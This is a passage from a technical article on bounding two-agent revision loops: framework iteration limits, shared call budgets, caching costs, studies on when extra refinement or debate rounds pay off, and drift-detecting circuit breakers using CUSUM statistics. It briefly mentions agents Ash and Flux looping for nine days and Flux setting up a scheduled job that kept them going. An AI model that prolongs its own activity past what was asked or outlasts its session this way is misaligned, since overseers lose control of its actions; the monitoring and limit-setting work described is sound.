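| LangGraph | Steps in the workflow | At most 5, if each agent is a separate step | The software raises an error |
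| OpenAI Agents SDK | Turns in one run | At most 5 | The software raises an error |

LangGraph and the OpenAI toolkit may allow fewer than five cycles because tool use can take up steps or turns. For example, if each agent in a LangGraph workflow calls a tool once before it answers, and requesting the tool, running it and answering are separate steps, one cycle of two agents takes six steps. A limit of 10 then runs out during the second cycle.

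CrewAI's iteration limit, `max_iter`, applies to a single agent, so by itself it doesn't limit how often two agents can hand work to each other. Hou and colleagues cite a 2024 user report of an endless loop in CrewAI with delegation switched on.

Default iteration limits offer some protection, and IAL-Scan accepts them as bounds. But a developer can switch them off, and removing LangChain's limit could lead to an infinite loop, according to its documentation. A developer should set the limit explicitly even when the default seems suitable, because a later version of the toolkit may have a different default.

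When a loop reaches its limit, the software can raise an error or end the loop quietly. An error is hard to overlook, but it may discard a usable draft unless the software has saved it. A loop that ends quietly returns some output, but this can be a thank-you note or a revision that no critic has seen. The software should record why the loop ended, so that the next program doesn't treat "limit reached" as "approved". How high to set the limit depends on how much each extra cycle improves the result.

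### Limits inside other limits

Suppose that a manager and a worker may run for 10 cycles. In each cycle, the worker may take 10 turns, and in each turn the software may try a tool call up to 10 times. Each limit looks strict, but together they allow

$$10 \times 10 \times 10 = 1{,}000$$

tool calls. The next table shows how the total depends on the outer limit.

| Cycles | Turns per cycle | Attempts per turn | Maximum tool calls |
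|---|---|---|---|
| 10 | 10 | 10 | 1,000 |
| 3 | 10 | 10 | 300 |
| No limit | 10 | 10 | No limit |

A shared budget is easier to reason about. The software keeps one counter for the whole job, and every call, at any level, has to take one unit from it before starting. A budget of 100 then allows 100 calls, however deeply the loops are nested. Agents that work in parallel have to use the same counter, or each would have its own budget of 100.

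A limit on workflow steps can also miss a loop inside one step. Hou and colleagues found such a loop in a virtual assistant published by NVIDIA. If the model returns an empty answer, the code adds a message asking for a real output and calls the model again, repeating this until it gets one. If the surrounding workflow treats this code as one step, the step counter doesn't increase while the loop runs. This may help explain why LangGraph, which has a limit on steps, still had more confirmed cases than any other toolkit.

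Automatic retries can let a loop run past its iteration limit if reaching the limit raises an error. Suppose a run stops with an error after 10 turns, and the program that started it retries after any error. Three attempts allow 30 turns, and unlimited attempts allow unlimited turns. The program should treat an exhausted limit differently from a temporary network failure.

Restarts have the same effect. The software behind Ash and Flux wakes each agent every 30 minutes by default to check whether anything needs attention. If each check came with a new limit of 10 calls, the agent could make 480 calls a day indefinitely. To prevent this, the software has to store the counter with the job and keep it across runs.

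A limit on calls also doesn't determine how many tokens the loop uses. If each message has 500 tokens and the software sends the whole transcript every time, 20 calls process about 105,000 input tokens and 40 calls process about 410,000, so doubling the limit almost quadruples the input. Hou and colleagues found that 19 of their 68 cases could fill the model's context window in this way. They recommend limiting both the size of the message history and the number of steps, and setting a maximum number of attempts and a timeout for every retry.

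### Two precedents in e-mail

E-mail systems have long had to deal with machines that answer each other. Each mail server that passes on a message adds a line to the message's header, and a server that finds too many of these lines rejects the message. This hop limit stops two servers from forwarding the same message to each other forever. Neither server needs information about the full route, because the count travels with the message.

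A hop limit doesn't stop two automatic holiday replies from answering each other, because each reply is a new message with a new header. Mail programs therefore mark automatic replies, avoid answering messages that carry the mark, and limit how often they reply to the same sender.

Agents also write a new message each time, so a counter in the message would restart with every reply unless the software copied the old count into the reply and added one. The models shouldn't do this themselves, because they could drop the number or copy it incorrectly.

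The rule against answering automatic messages would have prevented the exchange between Ash and Flux, but it would also prevent every useful conversation between agents. A looser rule would count the agents' messages since a person last wrote and stop the exchange at, for example, 20. Messages from scheduled jobs would have to be treated as automatic, or a job like the one Flux created could keep resetting the count. The nine-day conversation would have ended after 20 messages. In the earlier false alarm, a person was taking part, so the count would have kept resetting and the owner could have seen that Flux didn't need to be shut down.

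## How many cycles are worth running?

Another cycle is worth running if the improvement it is likely to bring is worth more than the cycle costs. The improvement usually shrinks with each cycle, and the cost grows if the software resends the whole history at every call.

Take the earlier example, in which every message has 500 tokens, including the task, and each call reads all the messages so far. Call $k$ then reads $500k$ tokens, so $n$ calls read

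$$500\,(1 + 2 + \dots + n) = 250\,n(n+1).$$

Ten cycles (20 calls) use 105,000 input tokens and fifty use about 2.5 million, which is 24 times the input for five times the cycles. Input per cycle grows from 1,500 tokens in the first to 99,500 in the fiftieth.

### Caching and truncation

Most of that input is text the model has already processed. With prompt caching, the provider stores the processed beginning of a prompt and charges less when a later call begins with exactly the same text. Anthropic's *Prompt caching* lists Claude Opus 5.5 at $4 per million ordinary input tokens, $5 per million tokens written to the cache and $0.20 per million tokens read from it. Output costs $20 per million tokens.

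The table applies these prices to the example. The two agents' prompts start with different instructions, so the agents can't share a cache. Each call is billed at the write price for the messages added since that agent's last turn. The truncated version doesn't use caching and keeps the latest 3,000 tokens, roughly Kaplanski's limit of 12,000 characters.

| Version | 10 cycles | 50 cycles |
|---|---|---|
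| Full history | $0.62 | $11.10 |
| Full history with caching | $0.31 | $1.98 |
| Truncated history | $0.41 | $2.17 |

Truncation can interfere with caching. Once the history reaches its limit, dropping the oldest message at every call changes the start of the history, so it no longer matches the cached text. The software could instead drop a larger block every few cycles and leave the start unchanged in between.

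A developer can also lose the discount by accident, such as by putting a line like "cycle 7 of 10" at the top of the prompt. By default, the stored text expires five minutes after the start of the last call that used it. If one agent spent six minutes on a search, the developer would pay the write price again for the other agent's whole history.

*Don't Break the Cache* (Lumer, Nizar and colleagues, 2026) measured savings of 41 to 80% with four models that researched questions on the web. Most of the savings came from a 10,000-token instruction repeated in every call, so agents with short instructions may save less in the first few cycles.

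A third option, used in *Rethinking Thinking Tokens* (2025), is to replace the history with a summary of fixed maximum length that the model rewrites every round. This keeps the cost per call from growing, but each rewrite can lose facts.

### Six drafts of each answer

Shrivastava tested whether stopping a loop when its text stops changing can save money. A writer and a critic answered questions from HotpotQA, a benchmark whose questions require facts from more than one document. Both agents received about four passages, some relevant and some not. Shrivastava used 20 questions to choose the thresholds and another 60 for the final test. Llama 3.1 8B served as writer, critic and judge.

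The loop ran once per question, writing six drafts each time, and Shrivastava then applied every stopping rule to those same drafts. Differences between the rules' results therefore can't come from random variation between runs, and testing another rule requires no new drafts.

The full version checks four rules in order, starting with the second draft:

1. Stop if the critic's comment begins with APPROVED.
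2. Stop if the last two step distances were both below 0.06.
3. Stop if the quality score has not risen since the previous draft.
4. Stop at the sixth draft.

The second rule, the convergence stop, requires two small steps in a row. This requirement, called a patience window, prevents one small edit from ending the loop. If several rules apply at once, the order in which the software checks them determines which reason it records. Checking the rules that don't need the judge first could save calls to it, but in the published pseudocode the judge scores each draft before any check.

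The loop can't continue past the sixth draft, because the draft counter rises by one each round and the fourth rule applies regardless of the text or which other rules the developer has switched on. Any loop with an effective bound is also guaranteed to terminate. This assumes that every call returns, so each call still needs a timeout.

The table gives the results on the 60 test questions, compared with always writing six drafts.

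| Stopping rule | Average drafts | Tokens | Quality score |
|---|---|---|---|
| After one draft | 1.0 | −86% | +0.030 |
| After three drafts | 3.0 | −53% | +0.001 |
| Convergence stop | 3.9 | −38% | −0.004 |
| Critic's approval | 6.0 | 0% | 0.000 |
| All four rules | 2.4 | +129% | −0.004 |
| Best draft in hindsight | 2.7 | +170% | +0.115 |

The convergence stop saved 38% of the tokens with no detectable loss of quality, but stopping after three drafts saved more. In practice the rule behaved much like a fixed limit of four drafts, probably because 80% of step distances in the test were below 0.06, so two in a row usually came quickly. The test also couldn't rule out a small quality loss of 0.02.

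Stopping after one draft gave the highest score of any practical rule, 0.700 compared with 0.670 for six drafts. That difference could be due to chance ($p = 0.17$), but nothing in these results suggests that the critic helped. The critic's approval never ended a run early.

Using all four rules shortened the runs but more than doubled the token count, because the third rule requires scoring every draft. The figures for the 20 development questions imply that scoring a draft used about 8,700 tokens, more than four times as many as writing and criticising one.

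These results come from one author, one small model and one benchmark whose short answers a single draft can often supply, so they may not hold for long reports. The judge is also noisy, and its score is an odd measure of quality. It averages four standard metrics, none of which directly measures whether the answer is correct. Two of them (context precision and context recall) normally rate the retrieved passages instead of the answer. The other two measure whether the passages support the answer and whether the answer addresses the question.

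### An answer that grew while it converged

In one of Shrivastava's examples of what a convergence stop can accept, the question was whether Cypress and Ajuga are both genera. The correct answer is no.

| Draft | Words | Step distance | Quality score |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 16 | | 0.54 |
| 2 | 82 | 0.144 | 0.62 |
| 3 | 110 | 0.027 | 0.64 |
| 4 | 162 | 0.007 | 0.62 |

The rule stopped the loop at the fourth draft. By then the answer to a yes-or-no question was ten times its original length, and it had gained 52 words since the third draft. The last step distance was only 0.007, presumably because the new words were about the same plants. The table doesn't show whether any of the drafts was right.

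Shrivastava counts this run as a success because it avoided generating two more drafts. That saved work, but the text was still changing when the run stopped. The second draft scored the same as the fourth with half the words, so it would have been better to return the second.

*Another Turn, Better Output?* (Javaji, Gauri and Zhu, 2025) found similar growth when the same Llama model repeatedly revised a research idea to make it more novel. After 12 turns, the text was more than 16 times its original length, yet fewer than one in ten of its short phrases were new.

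A convergence stop limits slow drift. In the earlier example of an embedding that turns by 10 degrees per cycle, it ends the loop at the third draft, with an anchor distance of only 0.06. But the software records the loop as converged, so a later program may treat the text as stable when it was still drifting. The rule does not stop a writer that alternates between two clearly different drafts, because the step distance never becomes small. A longer patience window reduces accidental stops but adds at least one cycle to every run.

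### The best draft in hindsight

The largest gain in Shrivastava's table, 0.115, comes from picking the highest-scoring draft for each question. Shrivastava concludes that deciding when to stop is easy and that finding the best draft is the open problem.

Some of that gain is probably not real, because the same noisy scores were used both to choose the draft and to measure its quality. If all six drafts are equally good and the judge's errors are independent with a standard deviation of $\sigma$, the highest of the six scores will be about $1.27\sigma$ too high on average. A $\sigma$ of 0.09 would be enough to produce the entire gain of 0.115. A fair test would score every draft twice, using the first score to choose a draft and the second to measure its quality.

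Picking the best draft would also use more tokens than the table lists, since the count seems to include only the drafts up to the chosen one. A real system would have to write and judge all six drafts before picking one. Based on the token counts for the development questions, that would take about 63,000 tokens per question instead of 11,000.

The choice still matters, because later drafts are often worse. In *Refine-n-Judge* (2025), a model repeatedly revised its own answer, and the ninth answer beat the sixth in only 40% of comparisons. When a judge compared each new answer with the previous one and the software kept only improvements, quality rose steadily. A reliable check that takes little compute, such as a program's tests, would make this kind of selection much more practical.

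### Code with tests and code without

The best evidence that extra cycles can help comes from programming. In *Is Three the Magic Number?*, Kiecker, Reichmann and colleagues (2026) ran several existing programming tools with three inexpensive models, allowing up to ten repairs per task. After each failed attempt, the model received feedback such as a compiler error or a failed test. The table shows how much each repair increased the number of completed tasks relative to the previous step.

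| Tool and task | Repair 1 | Repair 2 | Repair 3 | Repair 4 | Repair 5 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Plain model calls, writing tests | 267% | 92% | 11.5% | 12.7% | 5.9% |
| LDB, translating code | 32% | 1.5% | 1.2% | 0.5% | 0.3% |
| OpenCodeInterpreter, tests in the first prompt | 4.6% | 0.7% | 0.3% | 0.3% | 0.0% |
| OpenCodeInterpreter, no tests in the first prompt | 871% | 11% | 2.8% | 1.0% | 0.8% |

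The first three or four repairs produced most of the gain in every case, and repairs after the first five to seven added almost nothing. The last two rows use the same tool. When the first prompt left out the tests, the model mostly failed until the first repair gave it the test results. A developer who includes the requirements from the start may therefore need fewer cycles.

*How Many Tries Does It Take?* (Arimbur, 2026) found the same pattern with seven models, with the first two repairs bringing 76 to 95% of the total gain. Repairs fixed about 77% of undefined-name errors but only 45% of cases where the code ran and gave a wrong result, probably because an error message that names the missing variable is more useful than one that only reports a wrong output.

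Arimbur also compared repair with generating five independent solutions. For Llama 3.3 70B, repair solved 93.3% of the problems with 112,000 tokens, and the independent solutions solved 90.9% with 231,000. But repair stopped at the first solution that passed, while independent generation always produced all five. If it had also stopped at the first success, and a fifth of the problems had needed all five attempts, it would have used about 83,000 tokens. Starting again can therefore use fewer tokens than another cycle, and it doesn't carry over drift from the previous attempt.

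Without test results, more cycles can destroy working code. After the first turn, Javaji and colleagues gave each model only its previous output and an instruction such as "Improve it". The stronger models' pass rates were highest on the first turn, up to 90% for Claude Sonnet 4, and often fell to nearly zero by the fourth. The models lacked both the task description and test results in the later turns, so the experiment can't show which absence did more damage.

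Late turns seemed to help in mathematics. When Llama 3.1 8B was told to elaborate on each step, its accuracy on hard problems reached about 82% by turn 12, compared with 34% when it was told "Improve it". These figures should be treated with some caution because a Gemini model graded all 12 turns together. It had the correct solution, but seeing the earlier turns may still have raised the scores it gave the later ones.

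Some tasks benefit from much longer loops. *ALE-Bench* (2025) uses optimisation problems, such as planning efficient routes, where a working solution can nearly always be improved. Four models refined their programs for four hours, receiving a score after every attempt, and their average performance rose by more than 400 points on the benchmark's rating-style scale. A limit of three cycles would have prevented most of that gain. The useful number of cycles seems to depend mainly on whether each one brings new and accurate information about what is still wrong.

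### When to end a debate

In a debate, agents answer the same question, read each other's answers and may change their own. One simple rule is to stop when they agree. *From Debate to Decision* (2026) found that this rule ended debates after 1.4 to 1.8 rounds on average, but accuracy in the debates that stopped early ranged from 68% to 95% depending on the subject. The paper's alternative keeps a set of plausible answers, calibrated on past questions, and stops only when one is left. This method settled fewer questions but got a larger share of them right.

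In *Sequential Consensus for Multi-Agent LLM Debates*, Morandi (2026) tested a more formal stopping rule with GPT-5, Claude Opus 4.6 and Gemini 2.5 Pro. After each round, a judge scores from 0 to 1 how closely the three agents agree. The software then takes the ratio of how often debates with right and wrong outcomes have produced such a score, and adds the logarithm of that ratio to a running total. The debate stops after eight rounds, or earlier if the total reaches 2.94 or −2.94, the thresholds for a target error rate of 5%.

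| Method | Arithmetic: accuracy | Arithmetic: calls | Multiple choice: accuracy | Multiple choice: calls |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| One vote, no debate | 99.0% | 3 | 94.4% | 3 |
| Five rounds | 99.0% | 15 | 93.8% | 15 |
| Adaptive stop | 97.0% | 4 | 94.2% | 32 |

On the multiple-choice questions, the agents agreed about equally strongly whether they were right or wrong, with average scores of 0.93 and 0.95. The running total hardly moved, so nearly every debate ran to the limit. Morandi argues that developers can use the calibration to detect this problem in advance. But each calibration used only 40 questions, and at 99% accuracy, 40 arithmetic questions produce fewer than one wrong outcome on average. Developers would need to collect many more failures to calibrate such a rule.

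A single vote was as accurate as debate on both benchmarks and used less compute than either kind of debate. None of the accuracy differences is statistically significant, and these benchmarks may be too easy for the models. On other tasks, *Do We Need Complex Topology Control?* (2026) found that accuracy was already close to its peak in rounds 2 to 5. A short fixed limit on those tasks did about as well as adaptive stopping and used fewer tokens.

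For debates between two agents, *HCP-MAD* (2026) adds a simple rule that may be worth copying. If each agent keeps switching to the answer the other has just abandoned, the software ends the debate and passes the question to another stage.

A system that decides when to stop a debate still has to choose an answer. *Meta-Moderator* (2026) trained a model to do both. In tests with Llama 3.1 8B on general-knowledge questions, the model scored 67.2% when it did both, 63.6% when it only chose the answer, and about 62% when it only decided when to stop.

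### Setting the limit from logged runs

A developer can use logged runs to find out how many cycles are worth running for a particular task. Those runs have to continue past every limit being considered, because a log that ends at the third cycle contains no information about the fourth.

In Arimbur's results, for example, Llama 3.3 70B solved 136 of 164 programming problems on the first attempt. The last two columns show the total value of repairs so far minus their cost, assuming that a solved problem is worth $1 and a repair costs either $0.10 or $0.15.

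| Repair | Problems still failing | Solved by this repair | Net value at $0.10 | Net value at $0.15 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 28 | 11 | $8.20 | $6.80 |
| 2 | 17 | 2 | $8.50 | $6.25 |
| 3 | 15 | 3 | $10.00 | $7.00 |
| 4 | 12 | 1 | $9.80 | $6.20 |

At $0.10 per repair, the best limit is three. The fourth repair solves one of the 12 remaining problems, so each attempt is worth about $0.08, less than it costs. The comparison should include only the problems still unsolved before each repair. The third repair solves a fifth of the problems that reach it, even though that is just 1.8% of all 164.

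Stopping at the first cycle that doesn't pay can be too early. At $0.15, the second repair loses money, but the second and third together gain $0.20, so it is safer to compare the totals for each limit. That gain is far too small to rely on here, since one more or one fewer solved problem changes the total by a dollar. When two limits are that close, the lower one is better because it gives the text fewer chances to drift.

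Many tasks produce a score instead of a pass or a fail. Let $b$ be the best score so far, $S$ the score of the next draft, $V$ the value of one full point and $c$ the cost of a cycle. If the software keeps the best draft, a worse one does no harm beyond its cost, so another cycle pays when

$$V \cdot E[\max(S-b,\,0)] > c.$$

Here $E$ is the average over possible next drafts. Suppose that each new draft is equally likely to score anything from 0 to 1, regardless of the previous one, and that a cycle costs 2% of the value of a full point. The expected improvement is $(1-b)^2/2$, which equals the cost of a cycle, 0.02, at $b = 0.8$. The loop should therefore stop as soon as a draft scores at least 0.8. On average this takes five drafts and earns 0.80 after costs, while always running six drafts, the best fixed number, earns 0.74. The rule comes from a classical problem in economics called Pandora's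 Box. *Optimal Stopping vs Best-of-N for Inference Time Optimization* (2025) applies it to repeated attempts by one model.

In a revision loop, each draft depends on the one before it, so the expected improvement from another cycle has to be estimated from data. In *Optimal Stopping of Self-Refining Foundation Models*, Hammar, Alpcan and Lupu (2026) estimated it from 50 programming tasks with ten logged iterations each. Expected gains shrank as the best score rose, and most of the improvement came within three or four iterations. They used these estimates to derive rules that stop the loop when the score passes a threshold, and report that the rules cost less than earlier stopping rules for the same quality. Their scores came from running the code. If a noisy judge assigned the scores instead, a draft scored too high by chance could end the loop too early.

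Whichever rule ends the loop, the software should return the best version that passed its checks. If two versions have the same score, it should return the earlier one, which has been rewritten fewer times. If none passed, it should report a failure instead of returning the last draft. *Synthesizing File-Level Data for Unit Test Generation with Chain-of-Thoughts via Self-Debugging* (2026) compares the output of round $K$ with the best of the first $K$ rounds. Developers can run the same comparison on their own logs to see how much worse the last draft is than the best one.

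The cost of a cycle should also include damage that the checks can't detect. If each cycle has a 2% chance of removing a rule unnoticed, and losing a rule costs $5 on average, each cycle costs another $0.10. In the programming example, that would double the lower price of a repair, and the best limit would fall from three repairs to one.

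## When should a circuit breaker stop a drifting loop, and what should follow?

A cycle limit chosen from logged runs is the same for every new run. If the limit is five because most runs benefit from five cycles, a run that begins to lose its task in the second cycle still continues for three more. A circuit breaker measures drift during the run and halts it when drift passes a threshold. This helps only if the threshold separates harmful drift from ordinary variation and the software has a better next step than continuing the loop.

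### Closed, open and half-open

Software developers use circuit breakers to protect one program from failures in another. In *Circuit Breaker*, Fowler (2014) credits Michael Nygard's book *Release It!* with popularising the pattern and shows how to program it. The pattern's states are named after those of an electrical circuit, which carries current when closed and stops it when open.

In the example, a program calls a remote service that sometimes fails to respond. While the breaker is closed, it passes on every call and counts the timeouts. Five timeouts in a row open the breaker. While it is open, the program gets an immediate error and the service receives no calls. In the simplest version, the breaker stays open until someone resets it. A more elaborate version becomes half-open after a delay and lets one trial call through. If that call succeeds, the breaker closes. If it fails, the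 delay starts again.

In a passage Romain quotes on a blog, Nygard writes that a circuit breaker can also protect operations inside a system. A cycle between two agents is such an operation.

| State | Remote service | Two-agent loop |
|---|---|---|
| Closed | Calls go through, and the breaker counts failures | Both agents run, and the breaker measures drift after each cycle |
| Open | Every call fails at once | The software calls neither agent and carries out none of their actions |
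| Half-open | One trial call goes through | The agents run one trial cycle from a restored state, without tools that change anything |

The delay doesn't carry over well. According to Microsoft's *Circuit Breaker Pattern*, it gives the system time to fix whatever caused the failure, and an overloaded server may well recover while nobody calls it. A drifted loop won't, because its state stays the same for as long as the loop is halted. The software has to change something before the trial cycle, such as the state, the instructions or one of the models. (The booksellers' prices on Amazon seem to have climbed again after a reset for the same reason.)

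In Fowler's circuit breaker, a successful call resets the failure counter to zero because it shows that the service works again. In a drifting loop, however, one faithful revision doesn't restore the facts that five earlier revisions removed. A drift breaker should therefore measure accumulated change, or keep a total that one good cycle can't erase.

His suggestion of separate thresholds for different errors does apply to loops. A breaker might open after 10 timeouts but after only 3 connection failures. In a loop, a dropped prohibition could trip the breaker at once, while a change in tone might have to last several cycles before tripping it.

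### Breakers, convergence stops and iteration limits

A cap on turns or tokens isn't a drift breaker, even if it's labeled as one, because it stops the loop at the same point whether or not the text has drifted. Shrivastava similarly criticizes iteration limits because they don't depend on whether the answer is still improving.

A convergence stop and a drift breaker both measure change in the text, but the first stops the loop when the latest change is small and the second when the total change is large. A loop may need both rules, since either condition can occur without the other.

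| | Close to the original | Far from the original |
|---|---|---|
| Latest change small | Convergence stop | Both rules apply |
| Latest change large | Continue | Circuit breaker |

When both rules apply, the software should check the breaker first. Otherwise it would record a success for a text that drifted and then settled. Neither rule replaces a check of the content, since a stable text can still be false.

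### False alarms over a whole run

The obvious way to set a threshold is to run the loop many times without interference and see how high its drift score normally gets. Suppose a developer picks the value that only 1% of these scores exceed. If successive scores are independent, the chance of at least one false alarm in 50 cycles is

$$1 - 0.99^{50} \approx 0.395.$$

| False-alarm rate per cycle | 5 cycles | 10 cycles | 50 cycles |
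|---|---|---|---|
| 1% | 4.9% | 9.6% | 39.5% |
| 0.1% | 0.5% | 1.0% | 4.9% |

Even a seemingly strict false-alarm rate of about 1% per cycle would stop about two in five healthy runs of 50 cycles. To stop only about 5% of them, the developer needs a rate of about 0.1% per cycle, and estimating that directly would take thousands of undisturbed cycles.

Working with whole runs is easier. Suppose the developer records the highest score in each of 19 undisturbed runs and uses the largest of these as the threshold. A new run of the same kind and length is as likely as any of the others to have the highest peak among all 20, so its chance of a false alarm is 1 in 20. This holds even if the scores within a run are not independent or don't follow a bell curve. *Real-Time Detection and Repair of LLM Agent Failures* (Dubey, 2026) uses a version of this method, setting each threshold at a chosen percentile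 of the peak scores in healthy runs.

The 5% false-alarm rate is an average over all the sets of 19 runs the developer might have drawn, so the threshold from an unlucky set could have a higher rate. The developer can test the threshold on fresh runs. If none of $n$ fresh runs triggers an alarm, the true false-alarm rate could still be as high as $1-0.05^{1/n}$ at 95% confidence (Şenol, 2026, *The Silent Cost of Conversation History in LLM Reasoning*). This bound is 22% after 12 runs without an alarm, and it takes 59 such runs to bring it below 5%.

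Undisturbed runs can also drift, and a threshold based on them would treat that drift as normal. Someone should therefore check the outputs first and discard the runs that went wrong. If hardly any are left, the developer should fix the loop before adding a breaker.

### A cumulative sum

A threshold applied to each cycle separately reacts slowly to drift that raises the score only a little. CUSUM (cumulative sum), a method the statistician E. S. Page published in 1954, adds up small deviations.

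Suppose a checker compares each output with a list of facts and reports the share of those facts it marks as missing or wrong. In good runs this score averages 0.03, mostly because of the checker's mistakes, with a standard deviation of 0.02. Then the agents begin to lose facts, and the average rises to 0.06.

The CUSUM starts at zero and follows

$$S_t = \max(0,\; S_{t-1} + x_t - 0.03 - 0.015),$$

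where $x_t$ is the score in cycle $t$. The 0.015, called the allowance, is half of the increase the developer wants to detect. Because of it, the total tends to fall by 0.015 per cycle in a healthy loop and to rise by 0.015 per cycle in a drifting one. The breaker trips when the total exceeds a limit, here 0.06. In this invented run, the drift begins in cycle 4.

| Cycle | Score | Score minus 0.045 | Total |
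|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0.02 | −0.025 | 0 |
| 2 | 0.05 | 0.005 | 0.005 |
| 3 | 0.03 | −0.015 | 0 |
| 4 | 0.06 | 0.015 | 0.015 |
| 5 | 0.08 | 0.035 | 0.050 |
| 6 | 0.04 | −0.005 | 0.045 |
| 7 | 0.05 | 0.005 | 0.050 |
| 8 | 0.07 | 0.025 | 0.075 |

The breaker trips in cycle 8, the fifth cycle of the drift, although no single score comes close to 0.09, three standard deviations above the normal average.

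If scores are independent and normally distributed, Siegmund's approximation gives the average number of cycles until an alarm:

$$\frac{e^{-2\Delta b} + 2\Delta b - 1}{2\Delta^2}.$$

Here $\Delta$ is the total's average change per cycle in standard deviations, ignoring the floor at zero, and $b = 0.06/0.02 + 1.166$. The 1.166 allows for the total jumping past the limit. In a healthy loop, $\Delta$ is −0.75 and the formula gives about 450 cycles before a false alarm. After the rise to 0.06, $\Delta$ is 0.75 and the formula gives 4.7 cycles before the alarm.

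For a single-cycle threshold, the average wait is 1 divided by the probability that one score exceeds the threshold. The table compares the rules and has an extra column for a smaller rise.

| Rule | Cycles between false alarms | Cycles to detect a rise to 0.06 | Cycles to detect a rise to 0.04 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Single score above 0.09 | 740 | 15 | 160 |
| Single score above 0.087 | 460 | 11 | 110 |
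| CUSUM | 450 | 5 | 40 |

The last two rows are the fair comparison because their false-alarm rates are nearly the same, and a rule that tolerates more false alarms can always react faster. Of the two, the CUSUM reacts in less than half the time. *Quickest Detection of Hallucination Onset* (2026) reports a similar advantage within single answers, where a CUSUM with learned scores reacted 11 to 13 tokens after a false passage began, while a method that judged each token separately took 31. Both methods had the same false-alarm rate, and the delays include only the passages each method caught.

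The last column shows that the CUSUM is slow to detect small increases. If the average rises only to 0.04, the alarm takes about 40 cycles, by which time most loops have ended. A smaller allowance would detect slow drift sooner, but it would need a higher limit to keep false alarms rare.

### Why a loop breaks the assumptions

Scores in a loop aren't independent, because each text starts from the last one. If a deviation carries over with a gain of 0.81, as in the earlier example of two agents, the random part of a long total varies about

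$$\sqrt{\frac{1+0.81}{1-0.81}} \approx 3.1$$

times as much as with independent scores. The CUSUM would then trip far more often than every 450 cycles. A single-cycle threshold suffers less, since high scores come in clusters without becoming more common overall. The bell curve is also only approximate here. It would put about 7% of healthy scores below zero, which is impossible for a share of facts.

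Calibrating on whole runs avoids both problems, because each undisturbed run's peak total reflects the loop's dependence. The developer can keep the allowance of 0.015 and set the limit from those peaks instead of the formula.

An alternative is to predict each observation from the earlier ones and look for a change in the prediction errors. *Sequential statistical inference for Large Language Models* (2026) suggests that monitors of language models may need to look for a change in how each observation depends on the past. Dubey built such a monitor. A small network, trained only on healthy runs, predicts an agent's next step, and a CUSUM adds up how far the real steps differ from the predictions. But slow drift is easy to predict. If each version is only slightly more cheerful than the last, the prediction errors will be small. None of the prediction-based monitors in Dubey's tests detected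 slow movement away from the goal.

The calculation also assumes a healthy period before the drift, but a loop has no such period if the push acts from the first cycle. A breaker therefore shouldn't take its baseline from the opening cycles of the same run.

A CUSUM set to detect change in the wrong direction is even worse. *Many Steps into One* (2026) mentions earlier work in which a badly specified CUSUM could take longer to detect a real change than to raise a false alarm. This would happen if a developer expected drifting agents to become erratic but they became more repetitive.

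### How alarms perform on real agents

Şenol observed something close to this. In his longer experiment, a scripted user sent a model 100 messages that changed a budget, a stock of goods, a laboratory procedure or a project schedule. After each message, the model had to answer a question that had one exact answer. The accuracy of GPT-4o-mini, Llama 3 70B and Gemma 3 12B fell from about 60% in the first five turns to about 10% after turn 20.

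For GPT-4o-mini, he also sampled several answers per turn and measured how similar their reasoning was. Similarity rose from 0.94 to 0.98 over the conversation, because the model had settled on wrong figures and reasoned from them in much the same way each time. A circuit breaker triggered by inconsistent answers would not have tripped.

Şenol also tested alarms in conversations where the questions became harder at a known turn. In the planned test, a CUSUM alarm tracked accuracy itself, which a deployed system normally can't observe. It detected only 6 of 18 changes for Llama and 1 of 18 for Gemma within 33 turns, partly because it couldn't fire before turn 40. A later version without this waiting period detected 14 of 18 for Llama, but also went off in 3 of 12 conversations where the difficulty never changed.

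A more basic obstacle is that one conversation provides little information. If a model is normally right 80% of the time, the smallest drop in accuracy that a window of 20 answers can reliably reveal is about 24 percentage points. Pooling 18 conversations lowers that minimum to 5 points. Pooling can show that a new model or prompt has made all runs worse, but it can't identify which run to stop.

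Dubey's results are more encouraging for failures that change what an agent does. He planted faults in nine sets of agent runs and measured how often the CUSUM monitor detected them.

| Planted fault | Share detected, by set of runs |
|---|---|
| Repeating the same actions | 48–100% |
| A series of tool errors | 17–100% |
| A sudden change of goal | 66–86% in four of five sets |
| Garbled data from a tool | 5–50% |
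| A document on the wrong subject | 0–20% |

The monitor detected unusual behaviour much more reliably than wrong content, which is the larger danger in a rewriting loop. It also depended heavily on calibration. A monitor calibrated on Qwen 2.5 7B and applied to Llama 3.1 8B barely distinguished good runs from bad ones and raised false alarms on 75% of the good ones. After recalibration on Llama, it ranked a random bad run above a random good one 88.5% of the time. A developer who replaces one of the two agents' models should therefore assume the old threshold no longer works.

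Simple checks did better on the same runs. One recalculated the agent's stated total from the data it had received, and another confirmed that it had made every required tool call. Together they caught 96% of failures with no false alarms in 63 healthy runs, while the monitor caught 54% and raised 11 false alarms. Dubey wrote the checks after inspecting failures in this set, which gave them an advantage, but they still caught 93% of failures in 120 later runs, again with no false alarms. Where a loop's task allows such checks, they should probably trip the breaker before any embedding distance does.

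Neither researcher tested two agents that revise each other's work. There seems to be no published trial of a drift-triggered breaker on a real two-agent loop, so nobody knows how many bad runs such a breaker would save or how many good ones it would stop.

### What to do after a trip

When the breaker trips, the software should do the following:

1. Block all further calls and actions, including tool calls in a queue and scheduled jobs like the one Flux set up.
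2. Save the log, with the scores, the threshold and the reason for the trip. Fowler recommends logging every change in a breaker's state.
3. Find the last version that passed an outside check.
4. Restart from that version or from the original task, with something changed.
5. Call a person if the breaker trips again.

The version just before the alarm is usually a bad choice in step 3, because a CUSUM trips several cycles after the drift begins. The last cycle in which the CUSUM's total was zero is a rough estimate of when the drift began. In the worked example, that was cycle 3, so the software should look for a checked version from cycle 3 or earlier.

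Going back to the original task discards more work but removes damage the checks can't detect. It is the safer choice when the only check is an embedding distance. In either case, the software should paste in the original wording of the task and the source facts.

The first restart can be automatic. But if a fault in the prompts caused the drift, the loop will drift again after a restart, so restarts need a limit that carries over from run to run.

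### Evidence on restarts

Dubey tested restarts on 55 runs with wrong answers that his simple checks had flagged. The software returned each run to the last step where the agent had gathered facts, then let it continue under different instructions. He repeated each test three times.

| What the agent received after the restart | Runs recovered |
|---|---|
| Nothing new | 16% |
| An instruction to check its work again | 36% |
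| The name of the failed check | 45% |
| What the check had found, with figures | 36% |
| An instruction to use its calculator | 28% |

Restarting without any new information recovered 16% by chance, so only the improvement over that figure is an effect of the message. Naming the failed check was the only message whose advantage was still statistically significant after correcting for testing five alternatives. It raised the share of successful runs from 52% to 73% over all 120 runs and didn't damage any correct ones.

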